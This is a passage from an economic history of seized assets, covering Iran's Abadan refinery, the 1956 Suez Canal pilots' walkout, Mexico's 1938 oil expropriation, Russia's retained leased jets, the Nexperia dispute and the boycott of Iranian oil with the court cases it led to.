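The best evidence on how well Iran could run Abadan without its foreign staff comes from Torkild Rieber, a former chairman of Texaco who had visited Iran as the World Bank's oil consultant. In February 1954 the refinery was making 3,000 tons of products for use inside Iran, and he estimated that it could have made 21,000 with a market for them. These must be daily figures, because Iran used about 940,000 tons of oil products in all of 1951, or 2,600 a day. The refinery's full capacity was 500,000 barrels a day, or about 68,000 tons.

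A refinery can't make more than its staff can manage, and it can't go on making more than its customers take away. So

output = the smaller of what the staff can make and what customers will take

Output is taken here as the smaller of what the staff could produce and what the refinery could sell. The Iranian staff could produce 21,000 tons, but without foreign buyers the refinery could sell only 3,000, so output comes to 3,000 tons. Keeping every British engineer would not have raised it, but the buyers' return would have raised it to 21,000 even without the British. The lack of buyers therefore explains the entire actual fall in output. It also explains why the refinery first shut down, since the tankers stopped coming weeks before most of the British left.

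Lack of skill would have mattered next. An output of 21,000 tons is 31% of capacity, not far from Time's prediction in 1951 that the Iranians would achieve "only patchwork efficiency" at Abadan. If income fell in proportion, s would have been about 0.3, too low to justify the seizure in the example where the break-even point was 0.5. The industry as a whole might have done better, because Iran could also have sold crude oil without refining it, and the fields needed fewer specialists. Rieber's figure is also a judgment that nobody tested by running the refinery as hard as possible, and the plant had been short of spare parts for two years.

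It is also unclear whether Iran would have needed 4,000 foreigners to return to full production. Rieber thought the consortium could manage with 350 to 400 foreign technicians at Abadan and 75 to 100 in the fields. He later advised the Iranian government in its negotiations with the consortium, so he may have been inclined to praise Iran's engineers. But the consortium's own hiring supports his estimate. In 1957, when Iran was producing more crude oil than it had in 1950, the consortium employed 510 foreigners, about an eighth as many as AIOC had.

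The consortium then moved Iranians out of senior jobs again. Iranians held seven of the top fifteen posts in the oil fields in 1955 but only two in 1958. The consortium's chairman explained that foreign staff would not work under an Iranian unless he was clearly superior to them. Two dozen Iranian staff resigned in 1956–57 and another 44 the following year, many to take jobs in Iran's newer industries.

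### What a canal pilot does

The Suez Canal has no locks. In 1956 most of its 103 miles were too narrow for large ships to pass in opposite directions, so ships traveled in convoys. A pilot stood on the bridge of each ship, telling the helmsman how to steer and the engine room how fast to go.

A week after the walkout, Time correspondent John Mecklin went through the canal on the Italian supertanker Coraggio, 14th in a convoy of 24. The ship was about as hard to pilot as any that used the canal. It was built as large as the canal would take, and its two propellers, turning within inches of the bottom, churned up mud and made the ship swing from side to side. The tanks were full of explosive gas left over from the last cargo, so a bump against the bank could have destroyed the ship. Steering was such a strain that the helmsmen changed every hour. The pilot, Ibrahim el Shiaty, had been at sea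 for 27 years and on the canal for ten.

The Coraggio got through the canal in ten hours. Its captain said this was his fastest transit in 30 years, and that his previous one had taken 18 hours, with a French pilot who had drunk so much wine that the crew had to keep him awake with coffee. One good trip with a reporter on board is weak evidence about the other 300 ships that week, but it does give an idea of the job. A pilot needs long practice and steady nerves, but he works alone, one ship at a time, and relies on no plant except the canal itself.

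### The walkout

The new canal authority and the old company began competing for the staff within days of the seizure. On 31 July 1956 Mahmoud Younes, who was running the canal for Egypt, cabled the company's New York office demanding that its employees report to him at Ismailia, on the canal. He would regard anyone who didn't as unwilling to go on working there (Gilstrap, *Le Delegue de la Compagnie*, 1995). The company told its employees to declare by 15 August whether they would stay with it. Those who stayed would get three years' guaranteed salary and a full pension, according to an MP's question to the foreign secretary (Hansard, 1956). A pilot who sided with the company could therefore leave Egypt without losing his income.

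When the talks on international control of the canal failed, 93 of the foreign pilots walked out at midnight on Friday, 14 September. One British pilot told Time, "We cannot work with a gun in our backs."

People disagreed afterwards about who had prompted the Suez Canal pilots to quit. British pilots denied that the West had pressed them to quit, according to the script of a 1956 newsreel held by Learning on Screen. An MP told the transport minister that the men had carried out the government's instructions, and the minister replied that the instructions were the company's (Hansard, 1957). A year later another MP accused the government of instigating the strike (Hansard, 1958). The company's part is the clearest. Dickson (2021), in *Egypt Attempts to Nationalize the Suez Canal*, writes that it enticed the pilots to leave in order to wreck the canal's operations.

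The accounts also differ on how many pilots left. By Time's count, the 93 who walked out left behind 65 others, only 33 of whom had experience of the canal. So 59% of all the pilots left, or 74% of the experienced ones. A week later, Time put the loss at two-thirds. Some histories give a larger loss because they start from the roughly 200 pilots on the company's books in July, and so include some who didn't walk out but were on leave and never came back.

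### Why the canal did not jam

The company and the two governments expected the canal to fail. They thought a backlog of ships at both ends would prove that Egypt could not be trusted with an international waterway and strengthen the case for taking the canal away. The scheme, which British officials called Operation Pile-up, required the pilots to leave all at once while many ships were waiting.

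A convoy of 13 ships left Port Said, at the canal's northern end, at half past two on Saturday morning. A second convoy of 29, the largest in months, entered from the Red Sea and reached Port Said on schedule twelve hours later. The canal authority ran two convoys a day at first and returned to the usual three within days.

Traffic didn't fall. Time reported that 2,432 ships had passed through since the seizure, 301 of them in the week after the walkout. That leaves 2,131 for the seven weeks before it, so the average in both periods was about 43 ships a day, slightly more than in 1955.

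The remaining pilots made up most of the difference by working harder. When 158 pilots shared 43 ships a day, each had to make the equivalent of one full-length trip every three or four days. With 65 pilots, each would have had to make about two every three days. When Mecklin met him, Shiaty was on his third full trip in five days. He called the work "really killing" and said he did it because it was his country.

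Egypt also had help from abroad. Dickson explains that Greece persuaded the Greek pilots to stay, partly for the sake of the large Greek community in Egypt. There were few of them, but only seven of the available pilots met the old company's standard for handling big ships, and four of those were Greek. Fifteen Soviet and four Yugoslav pilots arrived within days, and British Movietone News' *Canal Zone* (1956) shows the first Soviet group getting off a bus. Between 50 and 60 foreign volunteers were soon in training. The one who stood beside Shiaty taking notes was a German who had worked on the Kiel Canal. Sixty more Egyptians were to start work after only a month's instruction.

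The delay before the walkout probably helped Egypt more than anything else. If the pilots had left at the end of July, the new authority would have had to replace them with no notice. Instead it had seven weeks to look for replacements while the company's pilots kept the ships moving. Britain and France had reason to wait, since they were still asking Egypt to accept international control and a walkout would have ended the talks. But waiting made the threat of a walkout much weaker.

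Egypt was also lucky. The weather on the first day was perfect, and a few British and French ships eased the load by going around Africa. A single grounded tanker could have closed the canal for days. Time magazine doubted at first that the experienced pilots could keep up the pace, and the invasion at the end of October ended the test after six weeks. A longer test began when the canal reopened in April 1957. As of that June, the British transport minister had not heard of a single British pilot asking for his old job back. In 1958 nearly 18,000 ships passed through, about 49 a day, under pilots Egypt had trained or recruited.

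Egypt was running the canal in mid-September 1956, but shipowners were still paying 60% of the tolls into the old company's accounts in London and Paris or into blocked accounts elsewhere. Egypt let their ships through because turning them back would have broken Nasser's promise to keep the canal open and given Britain and France a reason to intervene. Measured by income rather than by ships, s was therefore no more than 0.4 in the canal's most impressive week.

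### What made the difference

The Suez Canal was simpler to run than the Abadan refinery. Guiding a ship is difficult, but one pilot's mistake does not stop other pilots from working unless the ship blocks the channel. A refinery's units feed one another, so a supervisor has to understand how a fault in one will affect the rest. The canal also had to be dredged, lit and policed, but Egyptians were already doing most of that work and did not walk out.

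Egypt was short of only one skill, canal piloting, and experienced ships' officers in any country with a merchant navy had something close to it. A month or two of instruction could turn some of them into usable pilots, whereas AIOC took five years to train an apprentice. Most refinery engineers worked for the big oil companies, which did not want Iran to succeed. Greece urged its pilots to stay in Egypt, while European governments were under pressure to keep their technicians from going to Iran.

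The share of local people in the workforce is a poor guide to how easily a host state can run a seized plant. Iranians made up 92% of AIOC's direct employees, while most of the canal's pilots were foreign, so by that measure Iran should have had an easier task than Egypt. The posts that foreigners hold and how soon others can fill them matter more. Iran had few people ready for the senior posts in 1951, but within two and a half years it had filled them well enough to impress its rivals.

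None of this decided the outcome at Abadan, because Iran never got as far as needing a full refinery staff. Its oil had to be shipped to buyers, and AIOC had more than 300 tankers, owned or chartered, along with the sales offices and many of the refineries that the oil would have gone to. Within a month of leaving Abadan, over 90% of that fleet was carrying other oil, and Iran's engineers could do nothing about it. At Suez, the customers brought their own ships, and their alternative was to sail around Africa, which added weeks to the voyage. If shipowners had refused to use the canal under Egyptian control, Nasser's skilled pilots would have had no ships to guide, just as NIOC's skilled workers had no refinery work and were sent to mend roads.

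### Mexico after 1938

Mexico's oil industry is a good comparison because, like Iran's, it lost its foreign staff and most of its foreign customers at the same time, but it kept producing. Jefroudi found that when Mosaddeq asked the government before nationalization how Iran could run the wells, officials replied by comparing Mexico, Venezuela and Colombia. They recommended the Venezuelan arrangement, in which foreign companies stayed on and paid more, partly because Venezuela's industry was so productive.

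President Lázaro Cárdenas expropriated the foreign oil companies on 18 March 1938, after they refused a pay award that Mexico's supreme court had upheld. The companies' foreign managers and engineers left. Crude oil production fell from about 47 million barrels in 1937 to about 39 million in 1938, a drop of 17%, then recovered to about 43 million in 1939.

Mexico was better placed than Iran to staff its seized oil industry. A 1931 labor law required most employers to fill at least 90 percent of both skilled and unskilled jobs with Mexicans, though it exempted managers. The oil workers also had a national union, which had just fought a long dispute with the companies and knew their operations well. In the first weeks after the seizure, union committees kept many sites running, and skilled workers became foremen and superintendents, much as Iranians did later. Mexico's refineries were also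 easier to run, since none was nearly as large as Abadan.

These advantages explain how Mexico could go on producing oil, but not who bought it. Foreign companies and their governments tried to close Mexico's export markets, and exports fell more sharply than production. But Mexicans were already using about two-fifths of the country's oil, and they used more each year. The new state company, Pemex, could sell to them without needing tankers or anyone's permission. Germany and Italy also bought Mexican oil until the war cut them off. Iran's home market took about 3% of the oil its wells had produced in 1950. If Mexicans had used as little of their own oil as Iranians did, Mexico's wells would probably have stood as idle as Iran's, even with good staff.

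Mexico did suffer from a lack of skill and capital, but the effects took longer to appear. Pemex drilled few new wells in its first years and came to depend heavily on one large field, Poza Rica, which the foreign companies had found before they left. It also hired thousands of extra workers, which raised the cost of producing each barrel. Time magazine had predicted a similar problem for Iran, whose engineers might keep the existing wells going but would be unable to open new ones. A host state that takes over a working oil field can rely on the previous owner's discoveries for years before a shortage of specialists reduces its output.

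## When the maker cuts off parts, software and supplies

In March 2022, Russia's airlines kept hundreds of jets that belonged to foreign leasing companies. They had enough pilots, mechanics and passengers to keep the jets flying, but Airbus and Boeing had stopped selling the airlines parts. In a supplier cutoff, the maker refuses to provide the parts, repairs, software or materials that a seized asset needs. This does no damage to the asset, and the new holder may notice little at first, but the asset earns less later as parts wear out and stocks run down.

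### The jets Russia kept

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were leasing about 513 aircraft worth $10 billion from foreign companies, according to figures from the consultancy IBA cited in FreightWaves' *Russian takeover of foreign-owned aircraft portends higher lease rates*. Aviation Strategy's *The Weaponising of Operating Leases* (2022) put the value closer to $11.5 billion.

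On 24 February the United States began to require a license for exports of aviation goods to Russia. The rule also covered foreign-made aircraft and parts with enough American content, as the lawyer Ata Akiner and a co-author explain, so a European maker could need a US license too. The next day the European Union banned exports of aircraft, parts and related technology to Russia, according to White & Case's *UK, EU and US aviation industry sanctions*, and gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their Russian leases.

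Russia responded by keeping the planes. A decree of 11 March barred them from leaving the country, according to White & Case's *Aviation Insurance and Other Claims Arising out of Russian Sanctions*. Three days later, a new law let airlines register foreign-owned jets in Russia and obtain Russian airworthiness certificates for them, Fortune (2022) reported. IBA counted 484 of the aircraft still with Russian airlines at the deadline. Aviation Strategy estimated that about 80 of some 500 had escaped, counting jets that were already abroad when the war began. These figures suggest that Russia kept roughly 420 to 480 planes, and the owners were left in dispute with their insurers over who should pay.

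The law did not force any airline to take a jet. Utair parked its nine foreign-owned 737s after they lost their airworthiness certificates, according to The Drive's *$10B in leased aircraft remain stranded in Russia*. But by late March airlines had re-registered more than half of the foreign jets still in Russia and were flying them on domestic routes, where the owners could not repossess them.

A certificate shows that a regulator has checked how an airline maintains a plane. The owners had registered many of the jets in Bermuda or Ireland, whose inspectors could no longer make these checks. Vinson & Elkins' *Key questions about aircraft in Russia* warned that the jets could lose much of their value because parts and repair shops were hard to reach and the maintenance records were in doubt. Buyers want a documented history for every important part, so a jet that came back in good condition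 could still be hard to sell.

Software was a smaller problem at first. Makers occasionally issue fixes for flight and engine computers, and airlines normally load a new navigation database every 28 days. A jet can usually keep flying without the latest fix, but not with a worn-out engine part.

### How the airlines coped

Reuters reported in August 2022 that several Russian airlines, including Aeroflot, were stripping parked jets for parts. Mechanics were still taking brake pads off grounded Airbuses in October 2026, according to *Russia Jails Its SCIENTISTS While Its Airlines Struggle for Spare PARTS* (Smart, 2026), a fiercely anti-Kremlin newsletter. Stripping a jet supplies parts for the others and leaves one fewer to maintain, but it also shrinks the fleet.

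Gray imports, which reach the buyer through middlemen without the maker's consent, slowed the shrinking of Russia's airline fleet. Reuters examined Russian customs records in 2023 and found that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts had reached Russian airlines in a little over a year, much of it through traders in countries that had not joined the sanctions. Russian workshops also took on repairs that the airlines had once sent abroad.

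These methods worked worst for the newest engines. By November 2024 airlines had idled 34 Airbus A320neo and A321neo jets, about half of all such jets in Russia, according to the Russian news site www1.ru (2024). The airlines were resting some of the jets to save engine life for the summer season. The engines were too complex for Russian workshops to repair, and sanctions and a worldwide shortage made replacements hard to get.

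Sanctions caused only part of this trouble. Pratt & Whitney's geared turbofan, one of the two engine types for the A320neo family, has had durability problems everywhere. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 648 jets out of service worldwide because of these problems in March 2025, or 28% of all jets with that engine. Russia's figure of about half covers a different month and a mix of engines, so the difference between the two figures only roughly measures how much the cutoff added.

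### The fleet in 2026

Meduza's *Nearly 20% of Russian airline fleets grounded this summer* (2026) reports the best recent count, which comes from the Russian business daily Kommersant. In the summer of 2026, 130 of the 673 aircraft at Russia's eleven largest airlines, or 19.3%, were not flying. CargoForwarder's *Russia keeps grounding aircraft* (2026) attributes all 130 to a lack of certified Western parts, tools or instruments. That is probably too many, because experts told Kommersant that an airline normally has about 10% of its fleet out of service. At that rate, 67 of the aircraft would have been out of service anyway. The other 63, or about 9% of the fleet, are the abnormal loss more than four years after the cutoff began.

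The loss was uneven. The state-owned Aeroflot group had 37 of its 349 aircraft out of service, which is close to normal, while the other airlines had nearly a third of theirs grounded. S7, the largest private airline, had parked 33 of 104, mostly because of engine trouble. Pobeda, Aeroflot's low-cost airline, was flying all 42 of its Boeing 737s. According to The Moscow Times' *Fleet Groundings Mount at Several Russian Airlines as Sanctions Strain Maintenance* (2026), airlines with more of the newer Western jets have struggled most to get engines, parts and repairs. Older models have been in service around the world for decades, so more workshops know how to repair them and more used parts are for sale. Aeroflot's state backing may also have helped.

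Passengers have hardly been affected so far. The Aeroflot group carried 26 million people in the first half of 2026, 0.3% more than a year earlier, according to Interfax's *Aeroflot Group's passenger traffic down 4.3% amid flight restrictions in June* (2026). But the airlines have little spare capacity. By early 2026 they were filling 89.5% of their seats, and foreign jets were retiring faster than new Russian ones could replace them, according to industry association figures reported in www1.ru's *Has the Russian aircraft fleet exhausted itself?* (2026). In October Moscow asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance. The jets would be Airbuses or Boeings, and the Vietnamese airlines would risk sanctions themselves, according to Euronews' *Russia asks Vietnam for planes as seized Western fleet falls apart* (2026).

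It is harder to tell whether flying has become more dangerous. In September 2023 a Ural Airlines A320 landed in a Siberian field after its hydraulics failed, and everyone survived. Russia's worst airliner crash of 2025, which killed 48 people in July, involved a Soviet-built An-24, not a Western jet. In June 2026 the regulator grounded three of the nine jets of Azur Air, the largest charter airline, after inspections found abnormal engine readings. The airline's jets had already made several unscheduled landings that year, according to Charter 97's *Russia's Largest Charter Airline Has A Third Of Its Fleet Out* (2026). Such incidents are consistent with growing wear, but airlines everywhere have some of them, and more groundings can mean that a careful regulator is preventing crashes.

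### Nexperia: a chipmaker in two halves

Nexperia is a Dutch company that mass-produces simple chips, such as transistors and diodes. A modern car contains hundreds of them. The Chinese company Wingtech bought Nexperia between 2018 and 2020 for more than 30 billion yuan, about $4.5 billion, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The Netherlands was therefore the host state and China the owner's home state.

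Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester print circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon. Other plants cut the wafers into chips, package them and test them. Before the dispute, about 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one such plant, in Dongguan in southern China, its Chinese management told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*). The company's European and Chinese halves needed each other to make most of its products.

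On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act of 1952, which no minister had used before. Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention* explains that the act lets ministers secure essential goods for an emergency and is separate from the rules for screening foreign investment. The order froze Nexperia's assets, intellectual property, business and staffing for up to a year. The Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025) says the minister could block or reverse company decisions that might harm the firm or Europe's supply of chips. The government accused Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, of improperly moving money, technology and product assets to a foreign entity.

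The second measure came from the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, after some of Nexperia's board members had gone to it. On 7 October it suspended Zhang and placed all but one of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an independent administrator. The state did not take the company. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* states that the shares remain the property of Wingtech's holding company and that the transfer is temporary. Many commentators still wrote of a seizure, Yole Group's *Nexperia's nationalization sparks unavoidable disruption in the global automotive supply chain* called it a nationalization, and Wingtech calls it expropriation. Wingtech has kept ownership but lost control, as happens in creeping expropriation. A court protecting a company from its own director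 can produce the same result.

### Two cutoffs

China responded four days later, on 4 October, when its commerce ministry barred Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). By 9 October Nexperia was rationing orders and had declared force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a supplier from deliveries it cannot make, according to TrendForce's *Dutch Government Seizes Control of Chinese-Owned Nexperia Over Alleged Technology Leak Risks* (2025).

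Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories could soon close, according to Lawfare. The Jerusalem Post reported that the parts makers Bosch, Aumovio, ZF and Hella were days from halting some production when relief came. The chips cost very little, and other firms make similar ones. But a carmaker that changes a chip may have to redesign and retest the part around it, which Modern Diplomacy's *Nexperia Chip Freeze Exposes Auto Industry's Hidden China Dependence* (2025) describes as slow and expensive.

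A trade deal between the United States and China eased the supply cutoff. On 1 November China announced exemptions for exports that met its criteria, according to DW. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, seven weeks after making it, and called China's steps a show of goodwill. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) stresses that the court case was independent of the order. The court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

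By then the Dutch headquarters had also stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, and each side blamed the other. Nexperia accused the Chinese unit of refusing to pay for wafers, opening unauthorized bank accounts and ignoring instructions. It offered to sell wafers directly to its customers, who would then have to arrange the finishing themselves. Some buyers kept getting chips by buying through Chinese subsidiaries and paying in yuan. According to Lawfare, European carmakers did not find a workable way around the shortage until January 2026, more than two months after China had eased its ban.

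In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation into Nexperia's management and kept Zhang suspended. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May, and in August the court there froze about 2.1 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. In November Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for building a rival supply chain, Li (2026) reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing the company or face fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the ruling had no legal effect in China, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

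Both halves of Nexperia have been finding substitutes. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers. The Chinese unit turned to Chinese wafer makers, reached trial production in July and August 2026, and expected its three main product lines to be independent of Europe by the end of the year. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, described the trial production as mass production in August, but a month later the unit's own head said only that the Dongguan plant was gradually recovering.

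The split was expensive. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that Nexperia took those losses in 2025 after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, though its revenue barely changed, at $2.04 billion. The losses equal nearly three years of its operating income before one-off items. Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026) reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 94% in the first half of 2026. That drop overstates the harm from the dispute, because Wingtech had also sold most of its electronics assembly business.

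ECFR's *When the chips are down*, published soon after the order, warned that the order could cause the shortage it was meant to prevent, as it did that autumn. The Dutch government could reply that Zhang was already moving technology out of Europe, and that the Hamburg and Manchester factories are still running under European management. Whether Europe would have lost more without the order depends on what Zhang would have done next, which the investigation may never establish. Nexperia's interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, said in November 2026 that the company's two halves could still reunite, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026). He added that the Dutch business was winning customers who wanted chips made without China.

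### Switching a machine off from afar

Some makers may be able to stop a machine instead of waiting for it to wear out. The best-known example is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and each one costs more than €200 million. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and its customer TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had ways to disable the machines if China invaded Taiwan. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that ASML had reassured Dutch officials about this.

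The Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* reports that the machines need regular servicing and updates, and that ASML can use that connection to force a shutdown. ASML declined to comment when TNW (2024) asked. The claim is plausible because ASML's software controls every machine, but it comes from anonymous sources, and nobody has publicly tested it on a machine in hostile hands. Whoever holds a machine might disconnect it from the network first, which could block the shutdown command but would also end the updates.

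ASML might not need a remote shutdown switch to stop an invader from using its machines. Evertiq's *ASML* notes that the machines depend on a large team of technicians and would stop working without them. A remote shutdown would mainly deny the invader the weeks or months of use before the first serious fault.

### How fast a cutoff bites

China's export ban disrupted European industry within a month, while four years of sanctions have taken perhaps a tenth of Russia's airliners out of service. Much of the difference comes down to simple arithmetic:

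months until a shortage = stock ÷ (monthly use − monthly replacement)

Suppose an airline has 120 spare brake units and uses 10 a month. With no new supply, they last 12 months. If gray imports bring in 6 a month, they last 30 months. If the airline also parks a tenth of its jets, it needs only 9 a month, and the stock lasts 40 months even before anyone strips the parked jets for parts. If replacements match use, the stock doesn't run out.

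A chip-packaging factory uses up wafers in everything it makes, so it stops when it runs out of them. Carmakers also held few spare chips, because storing parts costs money. A jet, by contrast, needs replacements only for parts that wear out, and a fleet of several hundred jets is itself a large store of spares. A remote shutdown would be the most extreme kind of cutoff, because the holder's spares would not help.

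Replacements arrive faster when more firms can make the part and are willing to sell it. Nexperia's Chinese unit needed less than a year to find new wafers because its chips are simple and China has many wafer makers. Russia has had more than four years and still cannot repair the newest Airbus engines. Rules also affect how soon a replacement can be used. Carmakers must test a new chip before using it, whereas Russia's government could issue its own certificates and accept more risk.

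The delay also affects whether the threat of a cutoff deters a seizure. In the earlier example, the host could run the plant well for three years before the machinery wore out, so it would still gain from seizing the plant if its leader discounted the future at more than about 26% a year. The Russian jets have already lasted longer than three years. A leader who expects a seized asset to keep working until after the next election has little reason to fear a cutoff, but one who expects factories to close within weeks has to take the threat seriously.

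## Boycotts of the seized asset's output

The owner of a seized asset can deprive it of customers as well as the supplies it needs to run. In a boycott, the owner and its allies refuse to buy, ship or pay for what the asset produces, and press others to do the same.

The boycott of Abadan's oil began in June 1951, when NIOC asked tanker captains to sign receipts acknowledging Iran's right to sell the oil they were loading. The captains refused, and shipments stopped. *The Annual Register* (Norouzi, 2026) reprints this account from the British yearbook of the same name. Signing would have undermined AIOC's legal position. On 30 June, Britain told Iran in a formal note that all the oil AIOC had produced, crude and refined, still belonged to the company.

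### Why no big company bought

AIOC warned possible buyers that it would prosecute them for dealing in stolen property, according to Time's 1952 report *Iran*. AIOC aimed the threat at small traders, because the large companies had already joined the boycott. Seven firms (AIOC, Shell and five American companies) produced almost all of the Middle East's oil and controlled at least half of the world's tankers.

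Iran seems to have expected the Americans to replace the British. According to the yearbook, the American companies showed no wish to do so. They had their own concessions to protect, and buying cheap Iranian oil would have shown the governments hosting them that nationalization was profitable. Gregory Brew's *The Collapse Narrative* (2019) reports that Britain and the companies feared the example would spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Kuwait, Venezuela or Indonesia.

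The seven were also used to working together. *States, Firms, and Oil* (Kanwar, 2000), a thesis based on the archives of AIOC and Shell, traces their cooperation from the interwar cartel to the committees that ran Allied oil supplies during the Second World War. Similar committees met in 1951 to divide the work of replacing Iran's oil. American antitrust law would normally have forbidden this, so Washington exempted the companies.

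### Replacing Iran's oil

In 1950 Iran produced about 660,000 barrels a day and exported nearly all of it. Brew writes that exports had fallen to zero by September 1951. Clawson and Sassanpour (1987), in *Adjustment to a Foreign Exchange Shock*, put production from July 1951 to July 1953 at roughly 20,000 barrels a day, which is about what Iranians used themselves. Iran's neighbors more than made up the difference:

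| Crude oil, thousand barrels a day | 1950 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 660 | 20 |
| Kuwait | 340 | 750 |
| Saudi Arabia | 550 | 830 |
| Iraq | 140 | 390 |

Output in Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq rose by about 940,000 barrels a day, one and a half times what Iran had lost. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because demand was rising and a large new pipeline from Iraq to the Mediterranean opened in 1952. But these countries had the reserves, and the same few companies could decide how fast to pump them. AIOC, which owned half of the Kuwait Oil Company, was getting crude from outside Iran at almost double its 1950 rate by the end of 1951, according to chairman Fraser's statement to stockholders, which Norouzi reprints.

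Refined products were harder to replace, as Time had predicted. AIOC raised the output of its other refineries from 8 million tons a year to 14 million and paid other companies to process 5 million more. Together these added 11 million tons a year, less than half of Abadan's capacity of about 25 million. AIOC bought most of what it still lacked from American suppliers, which used up dollars that Britain badly needed. *The Economics of Overthrow*, an essay published by the CIA, argues that British policy in the dispute was mainly about protecting those currency reserves. The boycott was expensive for Britain but bearable. Oil markets had recovered by early 1952, and Fraser expected AIOC to pay its usual dividend for 1951.

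### The Rose Mary

An Italian count, Ettore della Zonca, made the first serious attempt to break the boycott. He had started his oil company in 1938 by buying half a million tons of oil that Mexico had expropriated. He signed a ten-year agreement to barter Italian manufactures for Iranian oil and chartered the Rose Mary, a slow 632-ton tanker, to fetch the first cargo. Britain protested to the Italian government, which did nothing, and then to the ship's owner, who gave in.

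In June 1952, as the tanker neared the British colony of Aden, the owner radioed the captain to stop there, while della Zonca radioed him to keep going. Time reported that a tug carrying the owner's representative met the ship sixty miles out, and the ship turned for the harbor. Police sealed its tanks, which held 780 tons of oil. Clawson and Sassanpour write instead that the Royal Navy escorted the tanker in. Both accounts may be true, but if Time was right, Britain's most useful source of leverage was the shipowner. Asia Times describes a British naval blockade of Abadan, but a blockade in the legal sense would have been an act of war, and the navy did not stop the Japanese ship that called at Abadan the next spring.

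### Three courts and one clause

AIOC asked the Supreme Court of Aden for the Rose Mary's oil and won on 9 January 1953. It lost in Venice on 11 March, when it tried to have the Italian tanker Miriella's cargo impounded. It lost again in Tokyo on 27 May, when the district court refused to take custody of a cargo bought by the Japanese company Idemitsu Kosan, and the Tokyo High Court later upheld that refusal. A court in Rome also rejected AIOC's claim to Iranian oil in September 1954.

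The judges all had to decide whether NIOC had owned the oil it sold. Courts normally accept that a government can transfer property inside its own borders under its own laws. Otherwise, it would be risky to buy goods from a country that had had a revolution. But most legal systems allow some exception. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964, reproduced by Justia), a case about Cuban sugar, the US Supreme Court compared the rulings. It noted that the Aden court had refused to recognize a foreign seizure that broke international law, while courts in civil-law countries make exceptions for acts that violate their own idea of public order.

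The rulings then depended largely on a clause in Iran's nationalization law that let the government set aside up to 25% of oil revenue against AIOC's claims. *Anglo-Iranian Oil Company v Idemitsu Kosan Kabushiki Kaisha* (1953) records both sides' arguments about it. AIOC said the nationalization was confiscation because the clause permitted a deposit without requiring any payment, and Iran had paid nothing. Idemitsu replied that a law with a compensation clause was not confiscatory, that Iran had already opened the account, and that Britain had itself nationalized many industries. The court in Aden accepted reasoning much like AIOC's. The Italian and Japanese courts thought the promise of payment was enough to keep them from treating the law as void, and the Tokyo judges would not rule on whether the amount was adequate.

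Both readings were defensible. Iran had promised compensation, but 25% of the revenue from oil it couldn't sell was worth very little. The courts' circumstances probably influenced their rulings too. Aden was a colony of Britain, which owned most of AIOC. Italy and Japan were short of oil and of dollars to buy it with, and their citizens had lost nothing in Iran.

AIOC also had to show that a particular cargo had once belonged to it. In Tokyo it argued that the oil dated from before 1 May 1951, when the nationalization law took effect, and, failing that, that the oil's high octane rating proved it came from an AIOC refinery. The first claim was plausible because Abadan's tanks had been full when the refinery shut down. That claim would have weakened with every month that Iran pumped new oil.

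### What a lawsuit does to the price

A buyer who may lose the cargo in court will pay less for it. Suppose oil sells for 100 on the world market, the buyer has a chance p of losing the cargo, and the big companies can punish the buyer in ways that cost k per cargo. Leaving out freight and legal fees, the buyer should go ahead if

100 × (1 − p) − k > the host's price

If p is 0.5 and k is 10, the host has to sell below 40. If rulings in the host's favor reduce p to 0.1, it can charge nearly 80. A lawsuit can therefore hurt the host even when the owner eventually loses, because buyers demand a discount until the case is over.

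Idemitsu was a buyer with an unusually low k. According to Asia Times, it had imported gasoline from California until the big American companies cut off its supplies to keep control of the Japanese market. After that it had little left to lose by offending them. It also owned its tanker, the Nissho Maru, so there was no outside shipowner to pressure. The ship loaded at Abadan in April 1953 and brought 15,300 long tons of diesel oil and gasoline to Japan, at what Time called a special introductory price, averaging 5.35 cents a gallon. The Mossadegh Project's *Idemitsu Kosan and Iran* (2026) shows that while the ship was still at sea, the newspaper Yomiuri predicted that British and American companies would respond by flooding Japan with cheap oil. The tanker went back anyway and left Abadan with another load in June.

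After winning in court, Iran still faced its main problem, a shortage of tankers. The Nissho Maru's first cargo was about 124,000 barrels, or five hours of Iran's old production. To restore its exports, Iran would have had to ship five such cargoes a day. The voyage to Japan took three weeks each way, so this would have required about 210 tankers of that size. Hardly any were available outside the big companies while the Korean War kept demand for shipping high. In 1953, freight rates fell and independent owners began to have idle ships. More small buyers might have followed Idemitsu, but Mosaddeq lost power that August, four months after the first Japanese cargo.

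### What the boycott did to Iran

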